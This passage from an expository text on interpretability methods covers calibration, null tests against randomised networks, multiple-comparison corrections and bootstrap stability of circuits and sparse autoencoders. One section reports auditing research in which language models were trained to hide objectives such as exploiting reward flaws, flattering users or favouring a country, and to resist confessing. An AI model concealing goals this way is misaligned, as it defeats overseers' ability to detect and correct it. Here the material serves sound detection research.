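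Calibration can correct a physicist's count of decays, which is enough if the question is how many occurred. For a list of the heads that perform a task, it can attach a probability to each entry but can't produce a corrected list. To estimate these probabilities, the researcher groups the connections in the built networks by the score the search gave them and records what share of each group were true, such as 95% of those with the highest scores and 40% of those just above the threshold.

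Even the simpler correction to a circuit's size requires separate counts of missed and false connections, but some published scores combine them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on networks from InterpBench by *structural Hamming distance*, the number of differences between the recovered circuit and the true one. A distance of 20 could mean that a circuit is 20 connections too small, 20 too large or the right size.

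### Benchmarks with and without true answers

*MIB*, a widely shared benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), has one track for finding circuits and one for finding variables. Most of it compares methods without a known correct answer. The circuit track's main scores measure how closely circuits of various sizes reproduce the behaviour of four normally trained language models. The track also includes a fifth network, which the researchers trained to follow a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, and this is the only one whose true connections are known. On that network, a method's score is the chance that it ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing should give about 0.5.

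| Method | Known circuit: chance of ranking a true connection above a false one | GPT-2 small, same task: distance from the full network's behaviour (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, values from altered inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
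| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Exact patching has the best score in the second column and the worst in the first. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why it does not always score best: it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The first column comes from a single small network, and the random scores were 0.06 away from 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little, but the gap between 0.28 and 0.81 is too large to dismiss. A good score for reproducing behaviour on one network therefore does not guarantee that a method will find the true connections in another.

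In the track for variables, researchers propose an algorithm and test whether a method can locate its variables in a language model. For two-digit addition, the proposed variable is the carried 1. When the researchers altered the supposed carry in Gemma 2, a small Google model, every method performed at about chance. Either the methods failed to find the variable or the model adds in some other way, and the score is consistent with both. Researchers can still use the track to compare methods on the same hypothesis. A method that learns directions with the help of the proposed algorithm generally did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons.

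The same ambiguity affects comparisons with circuits found by hand. Gupta and colleagues point out that such circuits, including the published one for the Mary-and-John task, are not completely faithful and so may not be the ones the network uses. If a search method misses some of the published attention heads, it may have failed, or those heads may not belong in the circuit.

Researchers can also use known circuits to calibrate the faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues made many altered circuits of equal size by swapping some components of reference circuits for others. They then checked how often the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the network's answers on new prompts. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts, this happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the InterpBench task. With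 zeros, it happened in up to 70%. On one task, zeros also gave an altered circuit a higher score than the reference in 72% of comparisons, although those altered circuits reproduced 61 percentage points fewer answers on average. Because Geng and colleagues also replaced everything outside the circuit when they measured the answers, the check compares two measures of behaviour and does not show directly which circuit the network uses.

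### Synthetic activations with planted features

To test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can generate activations themselves instead of taking them from a network. They choose a list of directions to serve as the true features, pick a few at random for each example, add them up and train the SAE on the sums. The SAE should then recover the directions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and tested four types of SAE. When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, yet accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations, a figure researchers would normally consider fairly good. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models, TopK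 recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. All four then accounted for about 71% of the variation, so this common measure of quality did not reflect the difference in recovery.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has a larger set of planted features, with 16,384 in 768 dimensions. Some can be active only when a more general feature is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The researchers used each SAE feature as a detector for the planted feature it matched best and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Probes trained with the true answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available. The researchers also deliberately gave each SAE only 4,096 features, to imitate the shortage in language models.

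*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used these data to check several scores for ranking SAEs on real language models. One score measures how well deleting certain features removes an unwanted association from a probe. When many features were deleted at once, SAEs closer to the ground truth tended to score lower. Two other scores need real text or a real language model, so synthetic activations cannot calibrate them.

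The result of a calibration also depends on what is measured. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) planted features that all lay within a small region of the space. Their SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features. The same SAE would therefore pass a calibration for the claim "the network stores something in these few dimensions" but fail one for the claim "this direction is a feature".

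### Language models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can also train a full-sized language model to behave in a particular way and see whether investigators discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that rewards it, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. As a calibration, three successes in four attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Human teams also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. (Keeping the answer from the teams is a form of blinding, which a later section covers.)

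Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent that can start fresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then listed ten guesses, and a second AI model judged whether any guess was right.

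The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which uses another model to write many openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. However, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

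These figures are like the result of a closure test, since they cover the whole investigation and not just the instrument. In one case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming competitions in a model that cheats on coding tests, but the agent did not draw the right conclusion. The rates are also closer to recall than to precision, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A few apparent failures may be correct findings, since the original Llama model had quirks that nobody planted.

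When researchers train a behaviour into a model, they know that the model has the behaviour but not which components produce it. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, trained a model to flatter its users. Such models can be used to calibrate methods for detecting a hidden tendency to flatter, but not methods for identifying the attention heads that cause it.

### How far a calibration carries over

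The same objection applies to all of these cases. Researchers have a certified answer to compare with only if they force the network to use a particular mechanism, and doing so may make it differ from a normally trained network in ways that affect the score.

One reply is that built cases are easier than real ones, so a method that fails on them will surely fail elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues say this of the networks in InterpBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue similarly for synthetic features, which are designed to satisfy the assumption SAEs rest on. The argument is weaker for InterpBench, because its networks have the unusually small slopes that may handicap some methods. A method could therefore fail there and still work on an ordinary network. In both cases, success on the built examples does not show how well a method will do on real ones.

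Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider face a version of this problem. They need to measure the energy of photons but have no plentiful supply of photons with a known energy. They calibrate with electrons from the decay of the Z boson, a particle whose mass they know precisely, and apply the result to photons. Electrons and photons lose energy differently in the material in front of the detector, so the physicists simulate the difference and add an uncertainty for possible faults in the simulation. They check the result directly using a rarer decay of the Z boson that also produces a photon.

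To take the same approach, an interpretability researcher would first need to list the properties that might affect the score and measure how much each one matters. Existing results suggest that the effects are large. TopK fell from 99.9% to 43% when Korznikov and colleagues changed only how common the features were. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. If a new model were equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, a physicist would quote the midpoint with an uncertainty of the width divided by √12, or 37 ± 8%. This assumes that the new model lies within the range. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour emerged without being planted, because the narrow training used to plant it leaves traces that are easy to read.

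The built cases should also resemble real ones where the two can be compared. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled, specially trained and normally trained networks for 11 tasks, and removed the components it rejected. The accuracy of the specially trained networks tracked that of the normally trained ones more closely than the accuracy of the compiled networks did. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns already seen in language models. For example, the SAEs that reconstruct activations best are not the ones with the best features. This is reasonable evidence that a ranking of methods will carry over to language models, but weaker evidence that a rate such as 0.88 will, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features a language model has and how strongly they are related.

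The most convincing evidence would come from the target network itself, just as the photon check uses real photons. Researchers can already get this evidence for some measured quantities. For example, they can compute exact patching scores for a random sample of connections in any network, including a normally trained one, and compare them with attribution patching's estimates. The differences give a correction and an uncertainty for that network, with no need to extrapolate from other networks. A claim about which mechanism a network uses has no exact score to compare with, so researchers can check only its predictions.

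## Testing methods where there is nothing to find

A null test runs a method where the researcher has made sure that what it looks for is absent. If the method reports it anyway, its positive results elsewhere are in doubt. Ensuring this absence is easier than building a network with a known circuit, which may also not resemble a normally trained network.

### Background runs and a dead salmon

The physicist measuring gamma rays from a rock counted 200 per second. Cosmic rays and traces of radioactivity in the walls also trigger the detector, so the physicist removes the rock and counts again. If this *background run* gives 20 counts per second, only 180 of the 200 came from the rock, and the estimated emission rate falls from 2,500 to 2,250 per second. Astronomers can't remove a star, so they point the telescope at an empty patch of sky nearby and subtract this *off-source* count. Physicists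 can't shield a detector from gravitational waves, so they take the records of two distant detectors and shift one by more time than a wave needs to travel between them. Any match between the shifted records is a coincidence, and the number of matches shows how often noise alone looks like a wave.

The best-known null test in brain imaging used a dead salmon. The psychologist Craig Bennett recounts in Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) that he thought of analysing a scan of a salmon in 2008, while discussing false positives in scans of phantoms, the inert objects used to check MRI scanners. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues report showing the fish 15 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what each person was feeling. They then tested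 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume) for a difference between photographs and rest.

A *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as large as the one observed. At a threshold of p < 0.001, chance should produce about 8 false positives among 8,064 voxels. Bennett and colleagues found 16, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels, so false positives come in clumps and their number varies widely. After they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

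### What methods find in untrained networks

The closest equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. Image researchers were the first to try this, on *saliency maps*, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps as before. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained network. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should.

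Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were reset to random weights. The signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the classification, no longer matched those in the original map. Someone judging by eye could have missed the difference, but a correlation that included the signs dropped to zero almost at once.

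Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each feature from texts that activated it. The language model used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other examples. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

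A further control helps explain why. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance. A randomised network normally gives the same token the same starting vector, and its layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to identify the token. In an untrained network, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", and such features are easy to describe. To distinguish trained networks from randomised ones, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained networks but not in the randomised ones.

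Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. The gap in scores was wider in their smallest models, and they cite earlier work that found clear differences in one-layer language models and in networks trained on chess.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the network. In Gemma 2, they compared normal SAEs with versions that had random, fixed feature directions, random, fixed activation patterns, or directions kept close to their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 when used as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit facts. The baselines are not fully random, because the rest of each SAE still learns, and the directions kept close to their starting points could still turn by up to 37 degrees. The results show that an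 SAE can score well without freely learned features, but they don't show that a normal SAE's features are meaningless.

Probes can also succeed on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes feeding 300 sentences from film reviews into BERT, an early Google language model, with all its weights randomised. A simple probe predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable, using sentences it had not been trained on. If the word "awful" leaves a consistent trace in the activations, a probe can learn that the trace goes with bad reviews. The probe's accuracy is real, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

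### Comparing a score with its null distribution

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns these demonstrations into a general test:

1. Run the method on the trained network and record its score, *s*.
2. Make *B* randomised versions of the network.
3. Run the whole method again on each one, including any training of a probe, with the same data and settings.
4. Count how many of the randomised networks score at least *s*, and calculate

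p = (1 + number scoring at least *s*) / (*B* + 1)

Adding the 1s includes the trained network in the group. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 networks. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Suppose a probe for sentiment is 82% accurate on a trained network, and probes on 99 randomised networks average 70%, with a maximum of 75%. Then p = 1/100. The effect also shrinks, from 32 percentage points above guessing to 12 above the average for randomised networks.

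In tests of BERT, comparison with randomised networks eliminated some findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper also re-examined the probe that predicts where places are from their names in Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the trained token embeddings, which already carry some information about location, and randomised the rest of the network 20 times. At the last layer of the randomised networks, the probe still explained about 38% of the variation in location. The trained network did only slightly better, but by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the spread among the randomised networks, so it is almost certainly real. The exact strength of the evidence depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, because 20 networks alone cannot give a p-value below 0.048.

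Physicists can subtract the background from a gamma-ray measurement because counts from the rock and from the walls add up. Probe accuracies do not necessarily add, because a trained layer may replace information that a random layer would have passed on. The 12-point difference in the example therefore compares two kinds of network and does not measure how much sentiment information training added.

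### Choosing what to randomise

Removing the rock leaves the rest of the laboratory unchanged, but randomising every weight also removes much else, including the network's ability to process language. Researchers can instead choose a null that removes only what the claim is about.

| Null | What stays the same | What a clearly better score on the trained network rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights randomised | Architecture and input texts | Architecture and texts alone explain the score |
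| All weights randomised except the embeddings | Also the learned token vectors | The token vectors are enough |
| One block of layers reinitialised | The rest of the trained network | The other layers produce the score without that block's training |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Any set of axes would do as well as the network's own neurons |
| Early training checkpoint | Architecture and whatever the network learned first | Early, general learning is enough |
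| Labels shuffled | The network and its activations | The probe could fit arbitrary labels equally well |

The right null depends on the claim. A random rotation of the activations is a good null for the claim that single neurons stand for concepts, because it mixes the neurons. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can be rotated in the same way and score the same. For claims about how a network performs a task, a checkpoint from before the network could do the task is a demanding null. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues fail this test because they matched an algorithm to a network that could not yet perform the task.

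Reinitialising one block can mislead in the other direction. The later layers then receive activations unlike any in training, so the score may collapse from general damage even if the block didn't do the job in question. The scale of the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones resembled the trained network more closely than the original untrained network did.

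### Correcting for the number of places searched

A null test of one head or feature is not enough when the researcher has searched through many. If none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matters for a task and a researcher tests each at p < 0.05, the expected number of false positives is

144 × 0.05 = 7.2

If 144 attention heads have no real effect and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%, assuming the tests are independent. For an SAE with 16,384 features, the expected number of false positives is 819. Testing each head separately at 15 token positions gives 2,160 tests and an expected 108 false positives, enough to draw a convincing diagram.

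The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/144 ≈ 0.00035 for 144 heads and about 0.000003 for 16,384 features. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it discards many real effects. Researchers who can tolerate a few mistakes may prefer to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Suppose 1,500 of the 16,384 features pass at p < 0.05. Up to 819 of them, more than half, could be false. A false discovery rate of 5% would require a stricter threshold, at which only about one in twenty reported features is false.

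Particle physicists call the same problem the *look-elsewhere effect*. They often search for a new particle as a bump in a graph of how many events occur at each mass. The *local* p-value is the chance that background alone would produce such a bump at that particular mass. The *global* p-value is the chance of a bump at least as significant anywhere in the range searched. For *N* independent places,

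p(global) = 1 − (1 − p(local))ᴺ ≈ *N* × p(local)

where the approximation holds as long as the result is small. In December 2015 the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider reported a bump with a local significance of 3.6 standard deviations, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 6,300. After the correction, this fell to 2.0 standard deviations, or about 1 in 44. The bump disappeared when the physicists collected more data the next year. The correction had multiplied the p-value by about 140, close to the number of heads in GPT-2 small.

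The number of independent places is hard to determine, because neighbouring masses share events. Physicists can avoid counting them by simulating many experiments with background alone and recording the largest bump in each. Interpretability researchers can similarly compare the highest score among all the heads in the trained network with the highest in each of many randomised networks. If the trained network's highest score exceeds those of 20 randomised networks, p is 1/21 for the whole search. Testing the heads separately with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 2,879 randomised networks, because with fewer, no head's p-value could be small enough to pass.

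A physicist's null hypothesis can be exactly true, because a new particle may not exist. The analogy partly fails for a trained network, where hardly any head has an effect of exactly zero on any task. With enough prompts, the effects of almost all 144 heads would differ significantly from zero, even after a Bonferroni correction. A useful test is therefore whether a head's effect exceeds some minimum size, or exceeds the effects of parts that seem irrelevant.

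### Testing circuits against random circuits

An untrained network is too easy a comparison for a circuit because it can't do the task, so no part of it can reproduce or disrupt good performance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) instead compared published circuits with random circuits from the same trained network. It examined two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

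Three of their tests are strict. *Equivalence* requires the circuit to outscore the full network between 40% and 60% of the time. *Independence* requires that the performance of what remains after the circuit is removed be unrelated to the full network's performance. *Minimality* requires that every connection in the circuit matter. To decide how large an effect must be to count, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed a connection from one of those paths. They then looked for connections in the original circuit that had no more effect than the random ones, applying a Bonferroni correction.

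| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (completing a later year), GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

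Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a circuit passes unless the data show a fault, and almost any circuit would pass a test with too few prompts. They did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

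The other tests are more lenient. One compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections, but a random circuit can fail because it lacks a single essential connection. In another test, removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random connections from outside it. However, when the replacement values came from altered prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit also did more damage than removing the entire network. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Damage from removal alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

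### A low bar at a low price

The two GPT-2 circuits outperformed random circuits but failed every strict test, so a finding can be far from chance and still be a poor explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with randomised networks a very low bar. For example, the probe for review length could pass this comparison even if the network did not use length. The comparison also does not resolve non-identifiability, since several incompatible circuits can outperform the same null.

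A failed null test also needs interpretation. A background run is informative because the physicist knows the rock is gone. A random network's activations still carry information about which tokens it received, so the network is not a null for the claim that activations contain that information. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may correctly describe the simple processing a random network does. A high score on a random network is therefore a false positive if the claim is about learned concepts, but a true positive if the claim is only about tokens.

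Null tests take little time or computation in interpretability. A telescope loses observing time whenever it points away from its target, and a brain scanner must be booked for every control, but a researcher with a copy of a network can randomise it in seconds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several nulls, such as rotating the activations or shuffling the labels, need at most one extra run of the network over the data. Early checkpoints take little effort to obtain if the developer has published them, as the makers of Pythia have.

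Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an exception, because each randomised network needs a newly trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE. At that rate, 20 null networks would take ten days for a single layer.

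## Measuring how results vary with data, seeds and settings

A circuit that passes its null tests may still include connections that appear only because of the particular prompts the researcher used. In the muon experiment, random variation came from the muons themselves, because nobody can predict when a given muon will decay. A trained network produces the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the random variation in an interpretability result comes from the measurement rather than the network.

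One source of variation is the sample of inputs, since another set of prompts would have given slightly different average scores. Another is the random seed of any second model the researcher trains, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The seed is the number that determines the random weights from which training starts. Publishing it lets other people reproduce a result exactly, but does not make the result more certain, because a researcher who always uses seed 42 gets the same SAE and never sees the ones that other seeds would have produced.

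Settings such as the threshold for keeping a connection also change the result, but researchers choose them rather than drawing them at random, so the spread between settings is a systematic uncertainty. The next section shows how to combine it with other uncertainties.

### The bootstrap

The ideal way to measure the effect of the sample would be to collect many new sets of prompts and repeat the analysis on each. The *bootstrap* imitates this with the one set the researcher already has:

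1. Start with a sample of *n* prompts.
2. Draw *n* prompts from it at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some prompts will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Run the whole analysis on this new sample, including any step that selects connections.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times.
5. Use the spread of the results as the statistical uncertainty.

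Suppose a head's patching scores on five prompts are −2.0, −1.0, −3.0, −2.5 and −0.5, which average −1.8. One resample might contain −3.0 twice and omit −2.0, for an average of −2.0. Another might contain −1.0 twice and omit −3.0, for an average of −1.4. Over many resamples, the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the result is −1.8 ± 0.4. For a plain average, dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √5 gives nearly the same figure. The bootstrap is more useful for results that have no such formula, such as a list of connections.

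Resampling the prompts can take little computation. Attribution patching scores each prompt separately, so a researcher can store the scores and resample them without running the network again. ACDC has to start again for each resample, because whether it removes a connection depends on which ones it has already removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who used ACDC, needed about 736 GPU hours even though they drew only three sets of inputs for each model and type of token.

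### Measuring the overlap between two circuits

To express the spread of a hundred circuits as a number, researchers usually compare them in pairs. The *Jaccard index* of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. For circuits of equal size, values in between are lower than the fraction of connections each circuit shares with the other. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have 128 distinct connections in total, so their index is 72/128 ≈ 0.56. If the index is J, the shared fraction is 2J/(1 + J), so an index of 0.8 means that equal-sized circuits share 89% of their connections.

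The index also falls when circuits differ in size. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, circuits of 7 and 448 connections had an index of 0.016, or 7/448, so the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Dense circuits, however, overlap by chance. Two random selections of 31% of a network's connections have an expected index of about 0.18.

### How much circuits change when the data change

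The most detailed study of this variation is *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one of them further trained to follow instructions, on three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, the greater-than task (completing a later year) and subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject).

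They first computed exact patching scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt in the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half the mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when they used attribution patching, a fast approximation.

That spread describes single prompts. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces it to a tenth, so the average exact score of a typical connection would be uncertain by only about 5%. Circuits are less stable than this suggests because the search keeps or drops each connection based on whether its average is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.100 and a connection scores 0.102 ± 0.005, about a third of the resamples will drop it.

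Méloux and colleagues then used integrated gradients, the refined version of attribution patching, to search for circuits on 100 bootstrap resamples, on fresh datasets of the same general kind, and on paraphrased prompts. They did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts because the sentences were too simple. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits for the eight combinations of task and network they report.

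| Task | Network | Resampled data | Fresh datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mary-and-John | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary-and-John | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
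| Subject–verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

An average of 0.561 means that two equal-sized circuits from resampled data share about 72% of their connections. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement comes from a circuit with a single connection, and excluding that score lowers the average to 0.50. The averages also cover different cases, but for the five combinations tested in all three ways, they are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

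Resampling old data changed the circuits more than collecting new data did, which is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate new data. On the Mary-and-John task, circuits found in the basic Llama model disagreed with the full network on 66% of prompts when they came from resampled data, but on only 15% when they came from fresh datasets. A gap that large is hard to explain by sampling alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism withstands changes of wording better than individual connections withstand sampling noise. The datasets may also have differed in size or difficulty.

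Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only the circuit with one connection would meet this threshold. They want wider discussion before anyone adopts a threshold, and they note that they tested only one family of search methods on three simple tasks. They also note that the index counts every connection equally, so a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core. For GPT-2 small, the indices sometimes fell into separate clusters. The search may have been finding several distinct circuits, but a few borderline connections could produce the same pattern.

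### How much they change with the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method. For the instruction-trained Llama, they tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and replacement value, and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On the Mary-and-John task, the lowest index was 0.071, for two circuits with nine and six connections that shared one of 14 distinct connections. Both circuits disagreed with the full network on 69% of prompts, so the low index mainly shows that two circuits that match the network poorly can also differ from each other.

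The result for the greater-than task is more troubling. Circuits of 28 and 10 connections shared only three, an overlap index of 0.086, although each disagreed with the full network on only about 20% of prompts. Reporting just one circuit would have hidden this difference. On subject–verb agreement, the index never fell below 0.53.

When the researchers replaced clean values in GPT-2 small with values from noisy inputs, the circuits also changed with the amplitude of the noise. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. Some of this change is expected because each amplitude defines a slightly different measured quantity.

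*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) points out that some of the variation under resampling also comes from the scoring method. Integrated gradients multiply the average slope between the two inputs by the total change in the activation. This gives the wrong score if the activation changes mostly where the slope is small. Suppose the input moves from one version to the other in two steps. In the first, the activation rises by 9 and the slope is 0. In the second, the activation rises by 1 and the slope is 10. The output rises by 10, but the method multiplies an average slope of 5 by a total change of 10 and gets 50.

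Wu and colleagues instead multiply each slope by the change in its own step, which gives 0 × 9 + 10 × 1 = 10. They tested this method on four models and three tasks, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. Their circuits generally overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more, and were similarly faithful.

### When prompts are not independent

A better score does not help when different wordings use different parts of the network. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts built from several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks they examined and in Pythia-160m.

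A circuit search that averages over all the prompts blends the circuits for different prompt templates into one. Bootstrapping the prompts will not reveal this, because every resample contains nearly the same mixture of templates. The bootstrap uncertainty for the blended circuit may be small, but it does not cover templates the researcher never tried.

The remedy is to resample whole templates instead of single prompts. Suppose a researcher writes 100 prompts from each of ten templates. A head's average score varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.4, and its scores within a template vary by 0.5. Treating all 1,000 prompts as independent gives

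√(0.4² + 0.5²) / √1,000 ≈ 0.02

but the researcher has only ten independent examples of a template, so the correct uncertainty is

√(0.4²/10 + 0.5²/1,000) ≈ 0.13

which is six times as large. More prompts from the same templates would hardly reduce it.

Faithfulness can also vary greatly from prompt to prompt, but Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation harmless. For one prompt, the error in faithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. Calculating the score involves dividing by how much the full network's output changes between the altered and clean inputs, so when that change is close to zero, a tiny discrepancy produces a very large ratio.

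### Repeats as a yardstick

Researchers need repeated searches even when they only want to know whether two circuits differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the circuits that Pythia models use to copy common and rare tokens. In the largest model, circuits for tokens of different frequency had an average index of 0.366, and circuits from two independent draws of the same kind of token had an index of only 0.385. The difference of 0.019 is statistically detectable, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.030, but it is tiny compared with the variation between repeats. With only one circuit per condition, the index of 0.366 would have looked like evidence of separate mechanisms.

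### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with another seed is the equivalent of a bootstrap resample. The features come out in a different order each time, so the researcher has to match them across runs before counting how many recur. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another, choosing the pairs to maximize their overall similarity.

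Every feature has two directions, one that detects it in the activations and one that writes it back. Similarity was measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. A feature counted as shared if both its directions had the same partner feature with a cosine of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the much smaller Pythia-160m, the figure was 42%. Both SAEs in each pair were trained on the same data. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

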